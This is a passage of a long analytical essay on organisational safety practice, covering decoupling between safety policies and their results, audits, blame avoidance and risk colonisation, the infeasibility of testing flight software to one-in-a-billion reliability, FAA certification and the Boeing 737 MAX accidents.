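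The point about remedies is more useful in practice. If a crew isn't doing the nozzle test, the supervisor has to find out why and may need to enforce the rule, but if the test can't reveal the fault, an engineer has to redesign it. Both problems can be called "decoupling" as long as somebody checks which one has occurred.

Haack and Schoeneborn also called Wijen's trade-off too static. A company that makes a public promise for appearances may later feel bound by it, because critics can hold the company to it. Discussion with those critics may also change the company's goals. An empty policy can therefore be the first step towards an effective one, like the recoupling that other researchers have observed.

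Wijen partly anticipated this. He cited evidence that symbolic policies tend to become real over time, and he relied on training to persuade producers to share a standard's goals. But moral pressure is better at making organisations keep their promises than at making those promises effective. Critics can shame an operator into doing the monthly test it promised, but that won't make the test any better at showing what happens when the sprinklers are on.

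### Why ineffective policies last

Organizations can be slow to drop policies that don't work, and the British police are an example. In *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) cite a 2015 study by the organizational researcher Penny Dick, who showed that the police service's adoption of part-time working had only marginally increased the number of part-time posts. They treat this as means–ends decoupling, though the small increase might also mean that police stations hadn't really carried out the policy.

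Citing Dick, Voxted, Kappel and Hasle write in *Lost in Translation* that junior managers may deliberately create a gap between policy and practice, and that employees may widen it or help carry out what senior managers intended. A sergeant who can't cover the night shift with part-time officers has a reason to discourage applications to work part-time. Her superiors don't have to fill the shift, so they may go on believing in the policy.

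*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Stål and Corvellec, who found that managers are less likely to notice a gap between a policy and its intended results when the people running the policy and those who see its effects work in separate parts of an organization. Managers also find the gap easier to justify when the results are due only in the distant future. Both conditions are common in the prevention of rare disasters, where the people who wrote a procedure may have retired before anyone has to rely on it.

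Athanasopoulou and colleagues then asked how some companies keep the gap small. They compared four multinationals, which they called SouthMining, NorthMining, WaterCo and TobaCo. They conducted 81 interviews with managers at all levels and collected 70 reports, newspaper articles and web pages. Managers at all four companies named regulation as the strongest outside pressure for social responsibility, so differences in pressure probably don't explain the different results.

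SouthMining and WaterCo, where the gap was small, treated their programmes as experiments. They found out what was happening in a particular place and changed their practices to suit it. NorthMining and TobaCo collected information from across the company and used it to standardize practices. Their programmes were more consistent but less likely to achieve their goals. The researchers accept that consistency may help a company reduce some of the worst harm it causes, which is a considerable benefit when the harm is a fatal accident.

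The study supports Wijen's argument about local conditions, but its measure of success is weak for safety. The researchers judged a programme by whether managers and the people it was meant to help thought it had worked, taking the second group's views from newspapers, campaigners and similar sources. Villagers can tell whether a company has built the well it promised, but the crew of a gas platform can sincerely believe that a fire wall will work when it would fail.

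Experiments are also harder for outsiders to evaluate, as Athanasopoulou and colleagues point out. An auditor can compare a company's pumps in a morning if every platform tests them the same way, but if each crew has changed the test, she has to find out whether they adapted it to their pumps or left out the tedious parts. An operator could make this easier by recording why it changed the test and what result would make it change back.

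### What safety audits tell companies to fix

Audits could in principle close the gap, since auditors are free to ask both whether staff follow a procedure and whether it works. In 2019 the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan drew a distinction that helps in judging whether auditors ask both. "Safety work" is what people do in the name of safety, such as writing risk assessments and holding meetings. The "safety of work" is how well people avoid harm while doing their jobs. An organization can do a lot of safety work without improving the safety of work.

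*Audit masquerade*, a study by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examined 327 corrective actions, the changes that organizations are supposed to make after an audit. Hutchinson discussed the research on a podcast episode, *Do audits improve the safety of work?*, which reports a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety and raises the problem that audits can "fail silently". A broken pump is obvious when someone needs water, but an audit that missed it is not, because its report looks the same as one from an audit that had nothing to find.

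Suppose an auditor finds that nobody signed last month's inspection form for a crane. The company can get the signature and add a calendar reminder, or it can send someone to look at the crane. Only the second response could reveal a cracked hook. If most corrective actions are like the first, the company will be easier to audit next year, but its cranes will be in the same condition.

Paperwork is sometimes the right remedy, though. Correcting a map that shows a gas pipe in the wrong place could save a digger driver's life, while adding a handrail to a walkway nobody uses would achieve very little. So the number of actions that concern documents is only a rough guide to how much good an audit did.

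Audit records also leave out some of an audit's effects. A manager who expects the auditors on Monday may have the crane's hook replaced on Friday, and the audit's corrective actions won't mention it. A company may also close a corrective action without making the repair. Because the records don't show which accidents an audit prevented, *Audit masquerade* is better evidence about where auditors direct a company's attention than about how many people they save.

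Bateman summarized the research more boldly in the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, writing that audits weren't effective at detecting weak signals of disaster and worked more as a source of comfort. A list of corrective actions can't establish that by itself. To know what the auditors missed, a researcher would have to inspect the same sites independently and compare her findings with theirs.

Accident investigations provide a second look, but only at places where something went badly wrong. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analysed 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what an audit could have done differently, and identified nine kinds of failure. These statements show what investigators expect from a good audit. They are weaker evidence that a better audit would have prevented the accident, because investigators write with hindsight.

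Some criticisms of audits have little to do with means–ends decoupling. In Australia, Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011) criticized paperwork for its own sake, the scoring of audits, and auditors who lacked independence or competence. A better auditor would fix the last problem but not the first if the audit's criteria cover only documents, because a more conscientious auditor will request more of them. Scores can make matters worse when managers' bonuses depend on them, because a manager then has a reason to argue about half a point instead of asking what the auditor saw.

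Safety audits also differ from one another. The Institute for Work & Health's *OHS management audits differ in what they assess and how* (2009) reports on a study that found occupational health and safety audits in Ontario, Canada, varied greatly in nature and delivery. The institute advised employers to decide why they wanted an audit and what they hoped to learn before choosing one. For example, an employer who wants to know whether a crane is safe should choose an audit that includes inspecting it.

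### Safety forms in Greenland

Interviews can show what happens between audits, when nobody is preparing for a visit. Voxted and colleagues studied safety management at four large companies in Greenland, in production, construction, retail and transport. They held 88 interviews with 114 people, from chief executives to workers, in the capital, Nuuk, and three other towns. All the chief executives said a safe and healthy workplace was a high priority, but none chaired or joined the safety committee.

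Greenland's companies must carry out a workplace assessment, in which staff report on their conditions, at least every three years. The four companies did so to varying degrees and mostly without consequences. One safety representative knew that staff filled in the assessment and that someone in Nuuk monitored it, but couldn't name anything that had changed as a result. A manager at another company recalled a safety meeting with no agenda, where people asked each other whether they had anything new. They knew that someone had to bring cake after 90 days without an accident.

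Voxted and colleagues call this means–ends decoupling, but they use the term more broadly than Bromley and Powell do, to include policies that staff carry out in a weakened form. In some of their examples, nobody followed the policy. One middle manager described his site's safety organization in detail, but when the interviewer asked how often it met, he answered "Never". Another said his factory had held none of the four safety meetings planned for the year because of pressure to raise production. Enforcement might help at those sites, but it would do little for the representative whose colleagues had already filled in the form.

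Customers seemed to have more influence than the chief executives. When a customer asked for certificates and audits, local managers became far more interested in the work environment than usual. This suggests that outside checks can at least get managers' attention. But the companies were not chosen as examples of certified safety management, and the study has no injury figures to show whether this attention made anyone safer.

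A minority of units took safety seriously without much encouragement from above. At one of them, managers held a safety meeting every two weeks, and staff in the active units could explain in detail how they organized the work. Because the study lacks injury figures, we cannot tell whether these units had fewer accidents. But they belonged to the same companies and worked under the same law as the units that held empty meetings, so those empty meetings were not inevitable.

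The clearest case of compliance without a result came from a factory with poor ventilation. A middle manager hoped the workers would all rate it as bad in the workplace assessment so that he could get the money to fix it. The workers did think it was a problem, but the question was mistranslated into Greenlandic, so their answers didn't show this. Voxted and colleagues regard the mistranslation as an error, and say decoupling begins when a company knows about such a mistake and accepts it.

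## When safety documents manage blame

A manager can know that a safety form is useless and still have a good reason to fill it in. If somebody gets hurt, he can show the investigators that he followed the procedure. Some paperwork may therefore survive because it protects the people who produce it, even if it protects nobody else.

### Risks to the public and risks to oneself

Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, distinguishes primary from secondary risk. Primary risk is the danger that an organization or professional is supposed to deal with. Secondary risk is the danger that dealing with it will expose them to blame, liability or lost reputation. For a financial auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts contain a serious error, and the secondary risk is that investors will sue the auditor when the error comes to light.

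Many precautions reduce both the risk of harm and the secondary risk of being blamed for it. A safety manager who replaces a worn fire pump makes a fatal fire less likely, and so is less likely to be blamed for one. Problems arise when a precaution reduces only the secondary risk. Power's simplest example is the university reference. Lecturers have made their references blander over the years, which makes each of them a little safer from blame but deprives employers of a source of honest opinion. Employers now learn so little from references that they hire consultants to check applicants.

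Power thinks it is rational for a doctor, teacher or accountant to protect herself, and irrational for any one of them to stop alone, so he doesn't blame the individuals. The harm appears when most professionals protect themselves, because the public relies on them for frank judgements that may turn out to be wrong.

One objection is that the distinction is artificial for a company whose main asset is its reputation, since a threat to that reputation is a primary risk to the business. Power accepts that such a company is right to protect its reputation, but replies that the people inside it still face blame personally, so their interests can differ from the company's.

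Protecting a company's reputation and protecting the public can also require different decisions. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, because its calculations showed that disposal at sea would do the least environmental harm. Campaigners organized a boycott of its petrol stations, especially in Germany, and Shell lost money. Power traces modern reputation management to this episode. Financial auditors can ignore errors below a certain size, but even a small fine might damage a company's reputation. A company worried about its reputation therefore has no obvious threshold below which it can ignore a problem. Power, Scheytt and colleagues later argued in *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (2009) that this concern had become pervasive in organizations.

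Power offers little evidence that secondary risk management is growing. He noticed the change while clearing out 20 years of accountancy magazines, and he calls his observations impressionistic. The magazines could show that accountants were writing more about risk, but not how much of their work had become defensive.

### Three ways to avoid blame

In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three kinds of strategy that officials use to avoid blame, and a safety document can contain all three.

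Presentation means influencing how people see an event or a person's part in it. An operator might report that it has closed 90% of its hazards and list the open ones in an appendix, or call a small fire a "thermal event".

Delegation means arranging responsibilities so that the blame falls on someone else, or on nobody. A company can hire consultants to write the safety case for a platform and an independent adviser to endorse it. If the platform burns down, the managers can say they relied on these experts, who can say they relied on what the managers told them.

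Policy, in Hood's sense, means choosing rules and ways of working that are easy to defend. Suppose an engineer calculates that a fire wall should be thicker than the industry standard requires. If she builds to the standard and the wall fails, she can point to the standard, but if she persuades the company to build a thicker wall, she has to defend the extra cost every year without a fire.

None of these choices proves that anyone acted in bad faith. Every summary leaves something out, some work needs outside experts, and a standard often reflects long experience. A reviewer could ask whether the company would have made the same choice if nobody could be blamed for the result. A company without engineers would still hire consultants, but it would have little reason to call a fire a "thermal event".

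Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, found officials who recognized that their own documents were used defensively. They examined six British systems for regulating risks, including dangerous dogs and pesticide residues, and looked closely at three that had come under strong pressure to be more open. One of these supervised child sex offenders after their release from prison. A 1997 law required the police to record where these offenders lived, which made it easier to blame the authorities if a registered offender offended again.

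The police, probation service and other agencies responded by sharing more information and decisions, and by adopting written checklists for assessing each offender. Sharing gave each agency a fuller picture, but it also meant that no single agency would take all the blame for a tragedy. The stated purpose of the checklists was to improve decisions about where to use scarce resources. Many of the officials Hood and Rothstein interviewed said the checklists also gave them a procedural defence.

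These interviews are better evidence of motive than the documents alone. They still don't show whether the checklists made the assessments better or worse, since a form that protects an official can also remind him to ask an important question. Hood and Rothstein did find that some caution shifted the burden onto others. A few councils refused to house released offenders, and some housing organizations had to do more because local police and probation officers made cautious assessments to protect themselves.

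*Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, by Hood, Jennings and colleagues, tried to measure blame avoidance directly. It tracked press criticism after failures in school examinations in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, and estimated how officeholders' responses affected the level of blame the next day. The results were broadly consistent with theories of blame avoidance but did not precisely fit the researchers' hypothesis that officeholders respond in stages. They are also weak evidence about safety cases, because companies write those long before anyone is looking for someone to blame.

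### How a regulator's own risks take over

Regulators also face secondary risks. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) argue in *A theory of risk colonisation* that a regulator's concern for these risks can spread into decisions that are meant to be about risks to the public. They call this risk colonization. Henry Rothstein explained how it happens in an article in LSE's magazine (LSE, 2006).

The process starts because no regulator has complete control. Regulators have too few staff and too little knowledge, they share their work with other bodies, and some companies break the rules. Where oversight is weak, the resulting failures can stay hidden for years. In the early 1990s, for example, officials failed to enforce controls in British abattoirs against BSE, a cattle disease that can kill people who eat infected beef.

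Governments then tighten oversight. They move the work from ministries to independent agencies, and because voters can't remove an agency's staff, they require it to account for itself in more detail. The agency now has to record its failures and anticipate new ones, so the limits of its control become a risk to the agency itself. For example, an agency might be able to inspect only 200 of 1,000 factories a year. Few people would have known this under the old arrangements, but now there is a published list, and any of the other 800 factories could cause a scandal for the agency.

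The agency can reduce this risk by describing its whole job in terms of probabilities. It might say that it will inspect the 200 most dangerous factories and that some accidents will happen at the others. This is honest and probably a sensible use of its inspectors, but it also gives the agency a defence before anything has gone wrong. Power noticed that some regulators had begun to say openly that they were not insurers and couldn't be responsible for every failure. He doubted that this would calm people after a disaster, because a statistically tolerable loss is still a catastrophe for the people who suffer it.

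In the final step, the agency starts to manage the threat to itself as though it were a threat to the public. Rothstein's best example is HSE, which developed the concept of "societal concerns" to quantify and respond to public anxiety about matters the agency considered well managed, such as children's activity centres. An inspector who spends a day at a well-run activity centre because a newspaper might write about it has one day less for badly run factories.

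HSE could reply that public anxiety is a legitimate reason to act. Many people would rather prevent one accident that kills ten children than ten accidents that each kill one adult, and a regulator that ignored this preference would be imposing its own values. Rothstein himself points out that people may weigh risks differently from experts. The charge of colonization is fair only where the regulator acts to protect its reputation but presents the decision as one about safety.

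Rothstein also mentions councils that removed hanging flower baskets although none had caused an accident. In another of his examples, state agencies began treating offenders on probation, mental health patients and children in care as risks to manage. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because he chose them to show the effect. He acknowledges that the theory describes an idealized system in which officials must account for every gap. Real oversight is patchier, so he expects colonization to vary between fields. He also accepts that a regulator's fear for itself can help the public if it leads to more robust decisions.

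The theory also implies that regulators who pay attention to whatever might embarrass them may neglect dangers that newspapers ignore. Rothstein, in *Neglected Risk Regulation*, calls this "institutional attenuation", and his cases include radon gas in workplaces and chemicals that pass into food from plastic packaging. A slowly rusting pipe on a gas platform belongs in the same group until it causes a fire.

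Colonization can be visible in the documents themselves. In 2000 the body that funded English universities required them all to adopt risk management. Huber (2011), in *The Risk University*, examined a few of the resulting risk registers and found that the registers couldn't capture teaching and research, a university's main work. The universities used reputational risk as an all-purpose substitute, because almost any problem can damage a reputation. The study was exploratory and used registers from a single year, but a similar check on industrial registers would be easy.

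Many industrial companies rate each hazard for its effect on people and, separately, for its effect on the company's reputation. Suppose a company ranks its hazards by whichever rating is higher. A leak of harmless dye near a tourist beach scores one out of five for people and four for reputation. A loose ladder that could break a worker's leg scores three for people and one for reputation. The dye leak therefore ranks above the ladder on what is labelled a safety list. The company can avoid this by keeping separate lists for safety and reputation.

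### The file or the repair

A calculation shows why a manager might prefer paperwork to engineering. Suppose the chance of a serious accident on his platform is 1 in 1,000, and that he would lose 100 units of whatever he values, such as money and reputation, if he were blamed for one. His expected loss is the chance of an accident, multiplied by the chance that he would be blamed for it, multiplied by 100.

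In a hypothetical case, investigators blame a manager after 80% of accidents if his safety file is thin and after 20% if it is full. His file is thin, and this year he has time either to complete it or to make a repair that halves the chance of an accident.

| His choice | Chance of an accident | Chance of blame after an accident | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.08 |
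| Perfect the file | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Make the repair | 1 in 2,000 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Both, over two years | 1 in 2,000 | 20% | 0.01 |

The file is the better choice for him, though it does nothing for the crew. A full file also weakens his reason to make the repair later, because the repair would then cut his expected loss by only 0.01, instead of 0.04 with a thin file.

The result depends on how closely investigators read. If they recognize that a thick file is uninformative, and blame the manager after 60% of accidents, perfecting the file leaves him with an expected loss of 0.06, so the repair, at 0.04, is the better choice. With these numbers, perfecting the file is better for him only if it brings the chance of blame below 40%.

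The calculation also assumes that the manager cares only about blame, which is unfair to most managers. If he would mind the accident itself by more than 40 units, apart from any blame, the repair is still his better option even with credulous investigators. So a manager who dreads a death on his platform even half as much as he dreads the blame will choose the repair, provided he knows what each option does. A more common danger may be the manager who can choose the file with a clear conscience because he believes that perfecting it makes the platform safer.

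### When fear of blame gets something fixed

Fear of blame can also benefit the crew. Suppose the manager has perfected his file, and he counts the trouble of making the repair as a loss of 0.03 units. He won't make it, because it would save him only 0.01. Then an engineer sends him a written warning about the fault. If he ignores it and the accident happens, investigators will find the warning and blame him nine times out of ten, so his expected loss rises from 0.02 to 0.09. If he makes the repair and can show that he did, his expected loss falls to 0.01, or 0.04 including the trouble, so he makes it.

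The engineer may have written the warning partly to protect herself, but it still makes the crew safer. Hood similarly argues that blame can be useful because it can help to establish who is responsible for what. The duty holder roles introduced after the Nimrod accident are based on the same idea.

But the manager would have been better off if the engineer had never written to him, because his expected loss would have been 0.02 instead of 0.04. He therefore has a reason to ask her to raise such matters in conversation, or to promote someone who does. Fear of blame improves the record only if she can enter a warning without his permission, he can't delete it, and she fears being blamed for an accident more than she fears annoying him.

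In a 2016 essay for LSE, Power accepted that records can help, since well-designed checklists for pilots and surgeons save lives. But he wrote that many studies suggest people put as much effort into managing risks to themselves, by building audit trails they can defend, as into managing other risks, and that this may increase the overall risk. He wanted researchers to examine how particular documents affect what people notice and do, instead of relying on general claims about blame avoidance.

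### Does liability make safety reports better or worse?

The most favourable evidence for legal liability comes from medicine. Charles Vincent of Imperial College London told an LSE seminar that rising litigation in the 1970s and 1980s had been an important stimulus to awareness of patient safety. In his account, hospitals' risk management began almost entirely as legal and financial protection. It gradually came to deal with clinical problems and drew attention to the underlying problem of patient safety, which reviews of patients' records eventually revealed. This took many years, and we can't tell from his account whether hospitals would have discovered the problem without the lawsuits.

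Other evidence suggests that people's defensiveness doesn't closely follow their legal risk. Rothstein notes that British caesarean rates rose while legal claims against the National Health Service fell, and he suggests that institutions may misjudge their risks. This is weak evidence on its own, because caesarean rates can also rise for medical reasons or because more mothers ask for them. It is consistent with Power's view that organizations exaggerate imagined legal risks through their own internal rules. Power therefore doubted that liability law was the main cause of defensive reporting, and expected a change in the law to make only a small difference at first.

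The effect of liability probably depends on what people are liable for. An engineer who can get into trouble for what she writes will write less or use vaguer words, as lecturers do in their reference letters, while one who can get into trouble for failing to report will report too much. Power gives the example of British money-laundering rules, which the press expected to make accountants and lawyers send the authorities many reports to protect themselves. A safety regulator who receives 5,000 trivial warnings may miss the serious one.

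Some reporting systems try to avoid both problems by protecting the person who reports. For example, if American pilots promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system that NASA runs, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The protection excludes crimes, so pilots remain accountable for the worst conduct.

Measuring how liability affects the quality of safety records would require a more direct comparison than this evidence provides. A researcher could independently inspect equipment at two similar groups of companies, before and after a stricter law takes effect for only one group. Each time, she would count how many of the faults she found were already in the companies' records. She would learn little from the number of reports alone, since it could rise because people had become more honest or more frightened.

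Power proposes a political remedy, in which the public accepts that a reasonable professional judgement can turn out to be wrong and the authorities still punish outright rogues. But after a fatal accident, a reasonable mistake and a negligent one can look the same. Investigators can tell them apart much more easily if the manager wrote down his reasons and doubts when he made the decision, but he is unlikely to do so if he expects investigators to use his doubts against him.

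## Checking how a system was made instead of what it does

An investigator who reads a manager's notes after an accident is judging how he worked as well as what happened, but regulators often have to judge the work before anything has happened. They accept process evidence about how people designed and checked a system because they can't get enough property evidence about what it will do. This can look like a way to save money on a gas platform, but there is also a mathematical reason for it in the case of airliner flight software.

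### Three billion hours of testing

Aviation regulators expect any single failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a flight computer fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a run so long that a computer failing at exactly that rate would survive it only 5% of the time:

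$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

That is about 340,000 years. If the computer fails once in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have a different program and, strictly speaking, should start again.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing such software for long enough to measure its reliability is infeasible. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year. Butler and Finelli's example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first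 failure.

A realistic test proves much less. If ten copies run for a year without failing, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 29,000 hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood therefore calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

One way engineers have tried to get around this is to extrapolate from how a program improves as they remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a real experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

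Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't confirm independence to the level aviation needs, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably run for a century without doing so.

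### How aviation standards respond

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets objectives for developers to meet instead of requiring them to measure a failure rate. Developers first give the software a level based on what would happen to the aircraft if the software went wrong, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The number of objectives rises with the level, from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A. At Level D, for example, developers must show that they tested the main requirements. At Level A, somebody other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the objectives.

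The tests also become more demanding. Suppose a program may deploy the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At Level C, the tests must run every instruction at least once. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself, so a program that ignored the wheels would fail.

Tests done under the standard therefore provide some property evidence, because they show what the program did. But completing every activity doesn't show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours, and the standard doesn't claim that it does. Rushby wrote in 1993 that because nobody can measure how well the developers have done, regulators look at "how hard we tried".

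### What the inference assumes

To get from "they made it properly" to "it is safe enough", a regulator needs three premises:

1. The developers followed the process.
2. The process is known to produce systems that are safe enough.
3. This system resembles the ones from which people learned that.

An auditor can check how a system was made at a reasonable cost. She can pick a requirement, ask an engineer to show her the corresponding code and test, and ask the reviewer what he found. If he can't remember reading the code, his signature provides little assurance, like the signatures on the Nimrod's safety case.

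Showing that the process works is much harder. Butler and Finelli note that an experiment can show that a development method fails, but can't show that it produces software of the required reliability, because that would mean testing the software for the same impossible length of time. Claims about the process therefore face the same billion-hour problem as claims about the software. Developers do know that reviews and tests find faults, which supports the claim that carefully developed software has fewer faults than carelessly developed software. That claim is useful, but much weaker than a claim of one failure in a billion hours. There is also no good comparison group, because nearly all developers of critical airborne software follow the same standard.

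Resemblance is a matter of judgement, because every new system differs from the old ones in some way and an engineer has to decide which differences matter. A new sensor might matter, for example, but a new paint colour wouldn't.

Even a small doubt about these premises has a large effect on the final figure. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that the argument holds and the failure rate is one per billion hours, but sees a 1% chance that the argument fails and the rate is one per million hours. Her expected failure rate is then about 11 per billion hours, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument fails. More paperwork supporting the one-per-billion figure won't help her unless it reduces that doubt.

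### Judging the people who build aircraft

The sociologist John Downer has studied how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, approves new designs. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) argues that even a simple-looking test needs an expert's judgement. For example, to find out whether an engine can survive hitting birds, engineers fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots. The FAA contends that a faster bird would put less stress on the fan blades. An airline pilots' association doubted this, and critics pointed out that aircraft may fly at 250 knots at the heights where they meet birds. Settling the question requires knowing how those particular blades break.

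Most of the people who know a system well enough to check it are the manufacturer's own engineers. In 1989 the FAA found that its staff had delegated nearly all the certification work on the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400 because they didn't know the system well enough to contribute to the tests. The work went to "designees", experienced employees of the manufacturer whom the FAA appoints to check compliance on its behalf. According to Downer, congressional auditors estimated in 1993 that designees carried out 90–95% of the FAA's regulatory activities.

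He concludes, and repeats in the 2010 article *Trust and technology*, that the FAA assesses the people who build aircraft because it can't fully assess the aircraft. It judges whether an engineer is competent and will report a problem that his employer would rather not hear about. This resembles Power's control of control, but it depends more on knowing individuals than on reading their files.

An obvious objection is that the manufacturer pays the designees. Official reviews have mostly dismissed this worry because manufacturers lose money when their aircraft crash. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, passengers lost confidence in the DC-10, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, because a company whose future depends on a new aircraft is also under pressure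 to finish it, and an engineer who helped to build a system is unlikely to be the most impartial person to judge it. Still, neither he nor the official reviewers see a practical alternative, since a government that wanted its own experts would need an organization similar to Boeing.

### Why airliners are reliable all the same

Airliners crash less often than we would expect if nobody can test for a billion hours or prove that a process works. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) cites an estimate that a traveller who took one random flight a day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash.

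He explains this by the history of airliner design. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airliner for about 70 years, and they wait a long time before adopting anything new. Air forces had used fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer transmits the pilot's commands, and composite materials for decades before manufacturers put them in passenger aircraft, even though both saved weight and therefore fuel. Because designs change slowly, the record of old aircraft is good evidence about new ones. Manufacturers also investigate their failures in detail. In the early 1950s, two Comet airliners broke up because cracks had started at the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem, and airliners now have rounded windows.

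*Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) argues that a regulator who approves a new airliner is mostly predicting that it will perform like its predecessors. The tests and calculations matter, but much of their credibility comes from the fleet already flying. Downer uses this argument to question claims about other technologies, such as reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record.

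Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner without such a history. It was supersonic, with new wings, alloys and landing gear, and it had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a rate he considers far worse than that of ordinary airliners. But a single crash is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 flights and one in two million, so Concorde illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it.

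Service history has a similar limit for ordinary aircraft. Suppose 5,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year. Together they fly 15 million hours a year, so reaching three billion hours without a particular failure would take 200 years. To reach that total sooner, a regulator has to pool the records of several generations of aircraft, which makes sense only if they are alike in the ways that matter. So Downer's explanation also depends on the premise about resemblance. It can also be made to fit any successful innovation, because a supporter can always say afterwards that the innovation wasn't very new. Downer acknowledges that other researchers found many aviation engineers who regarded composites as a radical change.

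His explanation is also hard to separate from the more conventional one. Airliners have had stable designs and careful development processes at the same time, so we can't tell from their good record how much each contributed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX should have been an easy case for this approach, because it was an update of an aircraft that Boeing had been building since the 1960s and that had an extensive service record. On 29 October 2018 a MAX crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) reports 189 deaths in the first crash and 157 in the second.

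The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. In both accidents the sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous, so a perfect process for developing the code would have made no difference.

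The premise that failed most clearly was that the MAX's system resembled one already in use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the airliner's relied on one. An international panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without examining closely enough whether they suited the MAX.

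The safety assessment process had its own weakness, because it let Boeing assume that pilots would quickly recognize and counteract an unwanted MCAS movement. Boeing therefore rated such a movement in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and a lower rating calls for less scrutiny. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested the movement in a simulator without the faulty sensor reading that could cause it. In the accidents, the faulty reading also set off several other warnings, and the pilots had to make sense of them all at once. A process that matches effort to severity can't work if the initial severity rating is wrong. *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, an MIT thesis by Lopes Rose, likewise treats the accidents as exposing limits in the standards themselves.

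Not everyone followed the process honestly, either. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. This deception helps to explain why airline pilots knew so little about MCAS, but not why Boeing let one sensor control it.

An early commentary, *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019), blamed the FAA for deferring to Boeing and lacking the expertise to detect design failures. If Downer is right, some of that deference was unavoidable. But an engineer could have found this fault without a billion hours of testing, by feeding a false reading into a simulator and watching what an ordinary crew did. Downer himself, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, traces the MAX disasters to "avoidable design shortcomings", so they differ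 from what he calls rational accidents, in which the error lies hidden in the best available tests and theories.

The case also weakens the argument that a manufacturer's own interests will keep it careful. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) reports that by the end of October 2020, Boeing had lost 1,043 orders for the MAX through cancellations and removals from its backlog. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid such losses, but a manager who delays an aircraft faces the consequences immediately, while the crash he might prevent is uncertain and perhaps years away. Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around MCAS.

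### When process evidence is good enough

The best defence of process evidence is that nothing can fully replace it for very rare failures. It is available before anyone boards the aircraft, and a reviewer who reads a specification may notice a missing requirement that no test of the code would reveal. The airline safety record also suggests that regulators can rely on process evidence under the right conditions, although the record can't prove how much the process contributed to safety.

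One condition for relying on checks of how a system was made is a long record of similar systems, kept by people who investigate failures and publish what they find. A developer who has followed the same process on 50 projects without checking how the resulting systems performed has no evidence that the process works.

The regulator also needs to know what has changed. Downer points out that rules can require more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but can't define a light modification perfectly. A manufacturer will usually save money if the regulator accepts that a change is light, so the manufacturer's own description isn't enough. The manufacturer could list every difference from the earlier system and say what would happen if each one went wrong, and somebody outside the project could choose which to test. For MCAS, the list would have included the lack of a second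 sensor. This approach uses the available evidence about what the system does where the argument from how it was made is weakest.

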